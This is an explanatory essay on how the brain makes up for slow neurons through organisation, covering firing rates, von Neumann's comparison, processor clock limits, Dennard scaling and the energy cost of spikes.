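# Organisation versus switching speed in the human brain and in computers

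## Neurons, transistors and the speed gap between them

The human brain and the digital computer both process information with electrical signals in very large networks of small parts, but the parts differ enormously in speed. A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, sends about one pulse a second on average and a few hundred at most, while the circuits of an ordinary processor step forward several billion times a second. Yet a person can recognise a face or return a tennis serve in a fraction of a second, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. The usual explanation is the way the brain is organised. The brain does many things at once, its cells signal rarely, and it stores memories in the same connections it uses to compute. Whether that explanation works depends on what "speed" means and on what the brain is supposed to be better at.

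### The parts

A neuron has a cell body, short branches (dendrites) that receive signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the standard account of how a neuron works. There is a voltage across the cell's membrane. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon. At the far end, the spike triggers the release of chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. This junction is called a synapse, and its strength is the size of the voltage change it produces. Synaptic strength changes with experience, and most neuroscientists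 think that learning consists largely of such changes. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, which many writers treat as the brain's basic operation.

After a spike, a neuron needs a short recovery time, the refractory period, in which it either cannot fire or fires only in response to unusually strong input. This limits its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, which neuroscientists give in hertz (Hz).

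A transistor is a microscopic switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit that turns input bits into an output bit (an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1). Adders, memories and processors consist of such gates. Because signals take time to settle as they pass through a chain of gates, most digital chips have a clock, an electrical signal that ticks at regular intervals. At each tick the circuits store the results of one step and start the next. A clock rate of 3 gigahertz (GHz) means three billion ticks a second.

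A transistor has three terminals, while a typical mammalian neuron takes input from about a thousand other neurons and sends output to about a thousand more, as the neurobiologist Liqun Luo pointed out in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018). Much of the confusion about speed comes from treating the two as counterparts.

Nearly everyone puts the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this number to a study of four male brains and calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five female brains and got an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The difference hardly matters for an order-of-magnitude estimate, and 10¹¹ neurons is a fair round number. With 1,000 to 10,000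 synapses per neuron, Carlsmith puts the total at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

### Several things called speed

The average firing rate is the lowest of the brain's speeds and the least certain. According to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, electrode recordings from the living human cortex typically give averages between 0.1 and 1.4 Hz, though some studies report 4 to 7 Hz. Older measurements were probably too high because, as *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains, experimenters used to push a single metal electrode through the cortex until they found an active cell. Hundreds of neurons lie within range of the electrode's tip, so the need to search suggests that active cells are uncommon. Some researchers have proposed that more than 90% of cortical neurons are nearly silent.

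Nobody can yet measure the brain's average firing rate by counting every neuron's spikes, because no method captures single spikes from over 90% of a brain's neurons at once, in any animal (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Carlsmith estimated the rate at 0.1 to 1 Hz, giving most weight to calculations from the brain's energy use, since spikes take a lot of energy. He rejected the 100 Hz that several older estimates of the brain's computing power had assumed.

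A neuron's maximum firing rate is a different quantity, which experimenters can measure directly. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) used slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They injected increasingly strong half-second pulses of current into 92 neurons until the spikes began to fail. The cells reached an average of 338 Hz over the half second, or 453 Hz when calculated from the shortest gap between two spikes. The fastest cell briefly reached 856 Hz. These were fast-spiking neurons, a specialised inhibitory type, under artificial stimulation, so the figures show what cortical tissue can do at its limit and are a poor guide to how a typical cell normally fires.

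A neuron that fires once a second can spike at any moment within that second, and the exact moment can affect the cells downstream. Wang and colleagues recorded spikes about 0.27 milliseconds wide. Fast-spiking cells also sharpen the timing of their neighbours, because their quick inhibition leaves only a short window in which other inputs can add up. A reasonable working figure for spike precision is about a millisecond, though it varies considerably between circuits.

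At the level of the whole person, *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) puts psychological timescales at 50 to 200 milliseconds and the time for a sensory signal to reach consciousness at around 300 milliseconds. Responses take this long because the delays at successive synapses add up, which is also why a quick reaction leaves room for only about a hundred neural steps in a row.

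Chips also take longer to produce a result than their transistors take to switch. A modern transistor switches in a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but a tick of a 3 GHz clock lasts about 330 picoseconds, because a signal has to get through a chain of gates before the next tick. The time per useful result depends on the task. An addition may take a single tick, while fetching a number from main memory takes a few hundred. A language model that produces 100 words a second takes 10 milliseconds for each, or about 30 million ticks.

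So the famous ratio depends on which two numbers go into it:

| Brain | Chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate, 1 Hz | Clock rate, 3 GHz | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Length of a spike, 1 millisecond | Transistor switching time, 5 picoseconds | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Highest firing rate of any neuron, 1,000 Hz | 10¹⁰ additions per second | 10⁷ |
| Maximum rate of human fast-spiking cells, 338 Hz | Clock rate, 3 GHz | 9 × 10⁶ |
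| Conscious perception, 300 milliseconds | One word from a language model, 10 milliseconds | 30 |

The third row gives Luo's comparison, which is the source of the claim that the brain is ten million times slower than a computer. If the first row used an average rate of 0.1 Hz, the ratio would exceed 10¹⁰.

The first row is the most dramatic and probably the least informative. It compares how often a neuron sends a signal with how often a clock ticks, and a clock ticks even when the transistors around it have no work to do. The maximum rate is a better measure of how quickly each kind of part can repeat its basic action, and it gives a ratio of about 10⁷. The last row compares two unlike tasks, so it doesn't measure the relative speed of human and machine thought. But it does show that much of the transistor's speed advantage can be lost by the time a whole system produces a result, which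 is a reason for caution about claims that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

Computers and brains also differ in how fast signals travel along wires and nerve fibres. Farisco and colleagues write that computers process information up to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain, and they base this partly on the claim that electrical signals travel at close to the speed of light. They give that speed as 3 × 10¹⁰ metres per second, which is the figure in centimetres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 1.5 × 10⁸ metres per second, and the fastest nerve fibres conduct at about 120 metres per second. The difference is a factor of roughly a million, or six orders of magnitude.

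### Latency, throughput and serial depth

To make a loaf, a baker mixes the dough, lets it rise, shapes it and bakes it. Each step can start only when the previous one ends, so the recipe has a serial depth of four. If the steps take three hours altogether, the latency, or time from the start of the task to its result, is three hours. Throughput is the amount of bread finished per hour. A bigger oven and more bowls can raise the bakery's throughput a hundredfold, but the first loaf will still take three hours. It will be ready sooner only if the steps are quicker or there are fewer of them.

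A higher clock rate makes each step faster. Adding parts that work in parallel raises throughput, but it reduces latency only when a task can be split into independent pieces. Each step in a brain is slow, but a huge number of events happen during it. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one spike a second, they produce 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. The firing rate of a single neuron therefore indicates almost nothing about the brain's throughput. It matters a great deal for latency, though, and extra neurons cannot shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order.

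### Von Neumann's comparison

The mathematician John von Neumann was among the first to quantify the speed gap. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he estimated that a neuron needs at best about 1/200 of a second from stimulation to full recovery, while a vacuum tube, the electronic switch of the day, needs a millionth of a second. That makes the tube 5,000 times faster, but he lowered the figure to 2,000 because tubes in a computer almost never switch continuously at their top rate.

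Von Neumann returned to the comparison in the mid-1950s, during his final illness, when he had transistors to consider as well. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), lectures published after his death, he distinguished two ways of timing a neuron. A pulse that arrives at a synapse can trigger a new pulse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the neuron then needs about 15 milliseconds before it responds normally again. He considered this longer time more significant for a computing part. Tubes and transistors in large machines took between a ten-millionth and a millionth of a second, including recovery. He concluded that the artificial parts were faster by a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁵.

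He estimated that neurons, though slower than artificial parts, were better by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹ in both volume and power consumption. He divided the brain's power, which he took to be about 10 watts, among 10¹⁰ neurons and got a billionth of a watt each; a transistor used about a tenth of a watt, and a vacuum tube 5 to 10 watts. Dividing the neurons' advantage by the artificial parts' advantage in speed, he found that neurons could perform about 10⁴ times as many actions in the same time as artificial parts of the same total volume or power consumption.

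He concluded from this that neurons suit machines with "more, but slower, organs", so an efficient nervous system should take in and process many items at once, while an efficient computer should process them one after another. But he added that a serial procedure may be impossible to run in parallel without changing its whole logic, because some operations need the results of others. A parallel procedure made serial also needs extra memory to hold the intermediate results.

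Later readers have sometimes overstated the claim. The commentary *Von Neumann on the brain* says he concluded that brains solve problems faster than computers because brains have a parallel structure. In the 1958 book, he compares their efficiency, measured by how many actions fit into a given volume or power budget.

Von Neumann also saw parallelism as a consequence of neurons being tiny and using little energy. In the 1948 lecture he traced the difference in size between neurons and vacuum tubes to their materials. The gap that controls the current in a vacuum tube was about a millimetre across, while a neuron's membrane, the corresponding structure, was about a micron or less. A thousandfold difference in length corresponds to a billionfold difference in volume.

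Von Neumann's figures are now out of date for both neurons and computers. A recovery time of 15 milliseconds would limit a neuron to about 67 spikes a second, but the human cells that Wang and colleagues tested fired five times as fast. The figures for computers have changed far more. A big AI chip now holds on the order of 10¹¹ transistors and draws roughly a kilowatt, or about 10⁻⁸ watts per transistor. A neuron, on modern figures, uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. The neuron's energy advantage has therefore shrunk from a factor of at least 10⁸ to about 50, while its speed disadvantage has grown to a factor of 10⁷. By von Neumann's own measure, the transistor now outperforms the neuron by a wide margin.

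This removes the simple argument that the brain is efficient because its parts are small and use little energy. It doesn't make chips more efficient than brains at any real task, because a neuron with thousands of adjustable synapses does far more than a switch. If the brain still gets more done per watt, the reason has to lie in what each neuron does or how neurons work together.

### Which advantage?

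The thesis is that the brain makes up for its slow parts, and in some respects still outdoes computers, because of its organisation. The argument usually rests on three features. The brain works in parallel. Its activity is sparse and event-driven, meaning that few neurons fire at any moment and that they use signalling energy only when they do. It also stores memory in the synapses, where that memory is used. Luo's explanation relied almost entirely on parallelism. Farisco and colleagues also attribute the brain's performance mainly to its "hardware architecture", but they mean something broader than parallelism that includes the chemical variety of neurons and circuits nested within circuits, so evidence for one explanation doesn't necessarily support the other.

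Both versions assume that the brain has an advantage over computers. In 2018 Luo could cite recognising a pedestrian on a crowded street, lifting a cup of tea, and "conceptualization and creativity" as examples. As of late 2026, AI systems outperform people in many intellectual tasks, including research mathematics, so brains no longer have a general advantage in thinking to explain. Four narrower candidates for an advantage remain.

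The brain is ahead on energy use. *Hostages* (2026) compares its 20 watts with the megawatts that training a large model consumes over months. Twenty years at 20 watts comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours, while one megawatt for one month comes to about 720 megawatt-hours. However, a trained model can serve millions of people, so the comparison per task may be quite different. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes an energy gap of many orders of magnitude and attributes much of it to event-driven signalling and short wiring.

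People also learn language from far less data than language models do. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train Meta's Llama 3 with the 100 million words that a 13-year-old may have encountered, a ratio of 150,000 to 1. Models don't match children's learning even when trained on the kind of language children encounter. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts from individual children's lives improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but less well on meaning and knowledge of the world. Word counts somewhat overstate the child's advantage because they leave out what a child sees and touches.

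Humans are better than language models at continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing old ones. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes the models as largely static once deployed, and they lose whatever they pick up in a conversation when it ends. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight remedies and found none that coped well with every kind of change. Developers increasingly work around the problem by putting new knowledge outside the network, in external memories and stored skills, a shift that *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) documents.

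The comparison is least settled for perception and movement. Driverless taxis now pick out pedestrians on city streets every day, so one of Luo's examples no longer holds. The example of the cup of tea holds up better, because people still seem to be ahead of robots at handling unfamiliar objects in cluttered places. But a robot's failures at this may come from its hands or its training data as easily as from the organisation of its computer.

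## Why processors run at gigahertz and why they stopped getting faster

Most of each clock cycle is the time signals take to pass through chains of logic gates. Engineers shortened this delay for decades, but largely stopped in the mid-2000s because chips were getting too hot.

### What the clock does

A digital circuit keeps its intermediate results in registers, small storage elements that copy their input at each clock tick and hold the copy until the next one. A block of logic gates sits between one register and the next. At one tick, the first register sends its value into the gates, and at the following tick the second register copies their output. Between ticks the output is unreliable because some signals arrive before others. An adder, for example, may show several wrong sums in a row while a carry moves from the lowest digit to the highest. By the next tick, every circuit's result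 is ready to copy.

Engineers call the slowest route between any two registers the critical path. The clock period must be longer than the delay along this path, according to the University of Washington lecture *Synchronous Timing Constraints* (2026). In an example from MSOE's *RTL Timing Analysis*, the first register takes 22 picoseconds to release its value, three simple gates take 10 picoseconds each, and the second register needs its input to hold steady for 4 picoseconds before the clock tick. The total is 56 picoseconds, so the clock can't exceed 17.9 GHz. With slower parts (80 picoseconds for the register, 40 for each of three gates, 50 of steady input), the total is 250 picoseconds and the limit is 4 GHz. Signals can also arrive too early. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains, the old value has to stay in place for a short time after the tick, or the second register may copy the wrong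 value.

The slowest path limits the speed of every circuit on the same clock. A brain has no such master clock, so a slow circuit delays only the cells that need its output.

Designers can raise the clock rate without faster transistors by pipelining, or dividing a long block of logic into stages separated by registers. An instruction still has to pass through every stage, so it finishes no sooner, but a new instruction can enter at every clock tick, as on an assembly line. Part of a gigahertz processor's apparent speed therefore comes from working on several instructions at once, each at a different stage.

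### Why one fast processor made sense

The earliest electric computers, built in the 1940s, used mechanical relays as switches. The faster electronic machines that followed used vacuum tubes, which were expensive and liable to fail. Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), the design for one of the first computers to store its program in memory, recommended doing one operation at a time wherever doing two at once would need many more parts. Running the same few tubes faster was a cheaper way to get more work done than adding tubes. Programs suited doing one operation at a time, since they were lists of instructions to carry out in order.

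Transistors later became very cheap, but the single fast processor survived, largely because a higher clock rate speeds up old programs without anyone rewriting them. Extra transistors helped much less. Designers could use them to build hardware that finds instructions in a serial program that can safely run at the same time, but doubling the transistors raised performance by only about 50%, a relationship known at Intel as Pollack's rule. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study of why progress had slowed, reports that single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years. Some researchers were already arguing for several processors on one chip in the mid-1990s, but they got little attention while single processors were improving so quickly.

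### What each tick costs

Most chips since the mid-1980s have used a type of circuit called CMOS, which uses hardly any power while its output stays the same. It uses energy when the output changes, because the circuit has to charge or discharge its wires and the transistors they lead to. The resulting switching power is

P = aCV²f

where P is the power in watts and f is the clock rate. C is the total capacitance, the amount of charge needed to raise the circuit's voltage by one volt. V is the supply voltage, and a is the activity factor, the share of that capacitance that charges up in an average tick. A chip with most of its circuits idle has a low a, much as a brain with sparse activity has few cells firing.

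The energy of each switching event grows as the square of the voltage because a higher voltage moves more charge and also uses more energy per unit of charge. Going from 5 volts to 1 volt cuts this energy by a factor of 25. But transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so raising the clock rate usually requires raising the voltage too. If the two rise in proportion, power grows as the cube of the clock rate, and a 20% faster clock needs about 73% more power.

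Commercial processors show a similar but smaller penalty. If Intel's Pentium 4 were built in the same technology as the older i486, it would be about 6 times as fast but use 23 times as much power, according to figures that the National Research Council cites. Each instruction would use about four times as much energy.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years, shrinking the transistors kept this problem manageable. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the effect of dividing every dimension and voltage of a transistor by the same factor κ while multiplying the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside stays the same, and the transistor behaves as before but with smaller voltages and currents. They tested this by making transistors at two scales, with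 κ equal to 5, and the measured curves nearly coincided once they rescaled the axes.

The switching-power formula gives the consequence. Capacitance falls by κ, V² falls by κ², and the clock rate can rise by κ, so each gate uses κ² less power. It also takes up κ² less area. Power per square millimetre stays constant, even though the chip now has more gates and they run faster. Each new generation of chips typically had a κ of about 1.4. The result depends heavily on the voltage, as the multipliers for one generation show:

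| Quantity | If voltage falls too | If voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | 2 | 2 |
| Clock rate | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| Power per gate | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 |

The industry never followed the rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recount in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with old equipment. Voltage then fell in step with transistor size for several generations. But clock rates roughly doubled each generation, though faster gates alone would have raised them only 1.4 times. Shorter pipeline stages accounted for much of the difference. A clock tick lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Power density rose about thirtyfold, and the hottest processors approached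 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling.

Then voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its controlling terminal passes a threshold, but it never turns off completely. Heat gives electrons a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier. This leakage current increases about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, the leakage was negligible. Cutting the threshold to 300 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 100,000, and it flows through every transistor that is switched off, even in idle circuits.

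The spread of energies depends on temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired". This became a practical problem in the early 2000s, around the 130- and 90-nanometre generations. Designers could no longer lower the threshold much, and transistors are slow when the supply voltage is too close to the threshold, so the supply voltage stayed near 1 volt. Horowitz and colleagues add that designers allow some leakage deliberately, because a chip uses the least power for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Raising the threshold would reduce leakage, but the chip would then need a higher supply voltage to make up the lost speed.

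The insulating layer under the transistor's controlling terminal had also become too thin. When it is less than about seven atoms thick, significant current leaks through it, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Manufacturers addressed this in 2007 with a hafnium-based insulator, but that did not reduce leakage across the barrier inside the transistor.

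Neurons avoid the voltage floor because they rely on different physics. The proteins that open and close the channels in a neuron's membrane carry several charges that move together, so a small voltage has a large effect on them, and they work easily at about 100 millivolts. By the V² rule, a tenth of the voltage means a hundredth of the energy for the same capacitance. A neuron's membrane has far more capacitance than a logic gate, so this doesn't mean that a spike uses less energy than a transistor's switching event. But some of the brain's energy efficiency does come from its materials rather than its organisation.

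### The plateau

Intel's 486 started at 25 megahertz in 1989, and the company's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 150 times the clock rate. Intel cancelled the Pentium 4's planned successor that year because of heat. The Shape of Code dates the end of rising clock rates to 2007, though the year depends on which chips one counts.

Progress since then has been slow. The fastest current desktop chips from AMD and Intel, the Ryzen 9 9950X and the Core Ultra 9 285K, both reach 5.7 GHz, according to Wccftech's *Rumor Claims Intel Coyote Cove P-Cores For Nova Lake CPUs Have Higher IPC*. Intel's previous generation exceeded 6 GHz, so Intel's peak clock rate has fallen. These are boost clocks, which a core reaches only when power and temperature allow. An Intel laptop chip that TweakTown (2026) covered in April has a boost clock of 5.0 GHz on its fast cores and 3.8 GHz on its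 efficient ones. The Pentium 4 also ran at 3.8 GHz, 22 years earlier.

The chips due in 2027 won't have much higher clock rates. According to a leak reported by Notebookcheck (2026), Intel's next flagship will reach at most 5.5 GHz. HotHardware's *AMD Zen 6 And Intel Nova Lake-S May Both Debut In 2027* mentions a rumour that AMD's chips will reach 7 GHz, which would still be less than double the 2004 figure. Had the earlier trend continued, processors would now run at about 6,000 GHz, and a tick would be shorter than the time a transistor takes to switch.

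### Two slow units against one fast one

The switching-power formula also suggests a way to do the same work with less power. Suppose two identical arithmetic units, each running at half the frequency, replace one unit running at frequency f and voltage V. If they take alternate pieces of work, throughput stays the same. Each unit has twice as long to finish a piece, so its voltage can fall, ideally by half. Capacitance doubles, V² falls to a quarter and f falls to a half, so power falls to 2 × ¼ × ½ = ¼ of its original value.

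Real circuits save less power. Vesterbacka's lecture slides, *Low Power Electronics*, give figures from a 1995 paper by Chandrakasan and Brodersen for a circuit that started at 5 volts. Gates slow down disproportionately as the supply voltage nears the threshold, so halving the speed allowed the voltage to fall only to 2.9 volts. The wiring and switches that share out the work and collect the results brought the capacitance to 2.15 times the original. The circuit used 0.36 of the original power instead of 0.25, and took up 3.4 times the area. Pipelining the same circuit instead cut power to 0.39 of the original and took up only 1.3 times the area.

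A modern chip has less to gain from lowering its voltage, since it starts near 1 volt and the threshold is not far below. Horowitz and colleagues calculated how much extra energy it takes to make a basic 90-nanometre gate slightly faster, and found that it takes about 60 times as much at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Slowing a circuit down therefore saves a lot of energy if the circuit is very fast, but little if it is already slow. Circuits that run below the threshold are 100 to 1,000 times slower than efficient low-voltage designs, yet still use half as much energy per operation, mainly because current has more time to leak during a slow operation.

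Slowing a processor to the speed of a neuron would not make it as energy-efficient as a neuron, so slowness alone can't explain why brains use so little power. Two units running at half speed match the throughput of one full-speed unit, but each piece of work takes twice as long.

### From many cores to graphics processors

From the mid-2000s, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors, called cores, on each chip. Two simple cores can do up to twice the work of one if the software supplies enough work for both, compared with the 50% gain that Pollack's rule predicts for one bigger core. Signals also travel shorter distances inside a small core. Intel's Core Ultra 7 270K Plus, announced in 2026, has 24 cores, four more than its predecessor. HotHardware expects AMD's top desktop chip to go from 16 cores to 24.

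Extra cores don't remove the power limit. The National Research Council estimated that simplifying the cores could cut energy per instruction by at most a factor of about ten compared with the fastest single processors, because a core that is too simple loses speed faster than it saves energy. Programmers also have to divide the work among the cores, and coordinating them takes time. Végh (2020) points out in *Finally, how many efficiencies the supercomputers have* that adding processors beyond some number can make a job take longer.

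Graphics processors (GPUs) take the idea much further. Drawing an image means doing the same calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU can fill its area with small arithmetic units and leave out most of the machinery that helps a single program run fast. Training and running neural networks also consist largely of identical multiplications and additions, which is why AI developers adopted GPUs. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 16,896 standard arithmetic units and a top clock rate of about 2 GHz, roughly a third of a fast desktop processor's. Each unit can do a multiplication and an addition per tick, for a total of about 67 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The chip also has specialised units for multiplying matrices, which exceed this rate by a wide margin at lower precision.

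The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 could do about 15 billion FLOP/s. The H100's standard units do roughly 4,400 times as much with a clock about half as fast, and the chip draws about six times the power. The whole gain came from doing more operations in each tick, which also made up for the slower clock.

Smaller transistors made this possible. The H100 has 80 billion, 640 times as many as the Pentium 4, which had about 125 million. The remaining factor of seven came from giving a larger share of the chip to arithmetic. Since the mid-2000s, processors have gained performance mostly from parallelism, as the brain does, so parallel organisation no longer distinguishes the brain from the computers that run AI.

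Specialisation has helped too. In data from the National Research Council, chips built for a single application were about a thousand times more energy-efficient than general-purpose processors made with similar technology, partly because they passed results straight to the next circuit without storing them in memory.

### What a high clock rate still buys

A fast clock remains valuable when each step needs the result of the one before. If a billion additions each depend on the previous sum, a 5.7 GHz core doing one addition per tick finishes in about 0.18 seconds. A 2 GHz GPU would need at least half a second, and its other 16,895 arithmetic units could not speed up the calculation.

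Chip designers therefore keep some fast hardware for serial work. Horowitz and colleagues described an Intel server chip then in development, an Itanium processor. It raised its voltage and clock rate when a program was running serially and most of its circuits were idle, and lowered both in parallel stretches, keeping total power constant. They also suggested combining a fast, high-power core with an array of parallel processors on one chip. Many laptop and phone chips now use a similar design, with a few fast cores, several efficient ones and a GPU.

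The brain cannot match a processor at long chains of serial steps. The hundred neural steps of a quick reaction take about a third of a second. In that time, a single 5.7 GHz core can do nearly two billion additions, each depending on the last.

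## Why neurons fire rarely and what a rare signal can carry

Heat stopped clock rates from rising, and energy limits neurons in a similar way. Many cortical cells could fire far more often than they do, but each spike uses a lot of energy, and the brain's supply can sustain only about one spike per neuron per second, probably fewer in the cortex. A rare spike can still carry a useful amount of information, because both its timing and which cell fired can matter.

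### What a spike costs

Cells power most of their work with ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that releases energy when it breaks apart. A neuron uses much of its ATP to run pumps in its membrane. For each ATP molecule, a pump pushes three sodium ions out of the cell and pulls two potassium ions in. Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven (2013), in *Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency*, use this ratio to calculate energy use from ion flows. The pumping keeps sodium scarce and potassium plentiful inside the cell, and the inside stays about 60 millivolts negative relative to the outside. This voltage, called the resting potential, works much like a charged battery.

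A spike slightly reduces the ion gradients across the neuron's membrane. When the channels open, sodium rushes in and reverses the voltage, and potassium then flows out and restores it. Both ions move down their electrochemical gradients, so this movement uses no ATP. The pumps use ATP afterwards to move the ions back.

At each synapse, the spike lets calcium into the end of the axon. The calcium may make the axon release a small packet of transmitter, usually glutamate, into the gap. Glutamate opens channels in the receiving neuron that let in more sodium, which the neuron's pumps must then remove. Support cells called astrocytes absorb the glutamate, convert it and return it for reuse, which takes more ATP.

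Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated the energy these steps use in human cortex by scaling up an earlier analysis of rat neurons. An average human cortical neuron has about 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and 10 millimetres of dendrite, 2.5 times the lengths in a rodent, and makes about 17,500 synapses. Lennie assumed that half of these fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. On that assumption, one spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules. The currents in the receiving neurons account for 52% of this, the spike's journey along the axon for 33%, its spread back into the cell's own dendrites for 6%, releasing the transmitter for 5% and recycling it for 4%.

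An ATP molecule yields about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so a spike uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. The switching-power formula gives about 10⁻¹⁵ joules for a logic gate with a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads switching at 1 volt, roughly 200,000 times less. A spike does more than a gate, since it delivers a signal to thousands of places. But even divided among the 8,750 synapses that release transmitter, the spike's energy comes to about 20 times the gate's for each delivery, so the brain's low power consumption can't come from signals that use little energy.

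### How many spikes the cortex can afford

Lennie then estimated how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support. Brain scans show that a gram of human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP, so the whole cortex, at 475 grams, uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Drugs that block the membrane pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so the pumps use about 1.7 × 10²¹. Maintaining the resting potentials of neurons and glia (the brain's support cells, including astrocytes) takes 1.3 × 10²¹. That leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for pumping out the ions that spikes let in. Shared among 19 billion cortical neurons, this supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second each, or one every six seconds.

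Faster firing would soon take more energy than the body can supply. If its neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 spikes a second it would use more than the whole body. At 100 spikes a second, the rate assumed in several older estimates of the brain's computing power, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy. It normally uses about 9 watts, or 44% of the brain's consumption, so it would need about 700 watts.

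The average firing rate also limits how many neurons can be active at once. Lennie counted 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal. The cortex has enough energy for at most 1 neuron in 312 to signal this strongly at any moment, and only if all the others are silent. A single region can temporarily support more. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene, and Lennie calculated that this would support strong signals from between 1 neuron in 63 and 1 in 25. But if 3% of neurons were signalling strongly in each active region, only about a tenth of the cortex could be active. Lennie suggested that attention partly serves to ration this energy.

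The estimate of 0.16 spikes a second depends on the small difference between two larger numbers, 1.7 and 1.3, so modest errors in either one change it a lot. If the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the cortex could sustain an average of 0.02 spikes a second; at 60% it could sustain 0.30. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* estimates that around 45% of energy goes to work other than signalling, which would leave 55% for the pumps and raise the average to about 0.23. With the highest published figure for glucose use, it would be 0.51. Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all reduce the energy spikes need or raise the supply of energy, and got 0.94.

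Estimates of the energy a spike uses in the axon have also fallen since 2003. The earliest budgets for the rat brain relied on measurements from the squid's giant axon, which wastes a lot of sodium, according to the review *Synapses*. Measurements cited in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* show that sodium entry during a spike can be only 25% above the theoretical minimum. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a figure of 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP for a rodent's spike before it reaches any synapse, about a third of the older estimate. If the energy used by human spikes is lower in the same proportion, Lennie's average rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes a second. The correction is small because synapses use most of the energy, and recycling the transmitter's packets may use more than the early budgets allowed. An average of several spikes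 a second across the whole human cortex still appears to require more energy than is available.

### Checking the budget against other estimates

A rougher calculation for the whole brain gives a higher figure. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that 10 watts is available for spikes and that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each. It takes the energy of one synaptic event to be 0.1 volts × 10⁻¹⁰ amperes × 10⁻³ seconds, or 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A spike then uses 10⁻¹⁰ joules, so 10 watts is enough for one spike per neuron per second. If a millisecond is the brain's basic unit of time, an average neuron is silent 99.9% of the time.

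Their estimate of the energy per spike is half of Lennie's. They also give spikes about half of the brain's power, while Lennie's budget leaves spikes about 15% of the cortex's. These two differences explain most of the gap between the two average firing rates. The averages also describe different populations of cells. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that a cortical neuron uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as a cerebellar one. A calculation that assumes 10,000 synapses for every neuron can be right only to within a factor of several. *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG* cites whole-brain estimates of 0.1 to 2 Hz, a range that includes both results.

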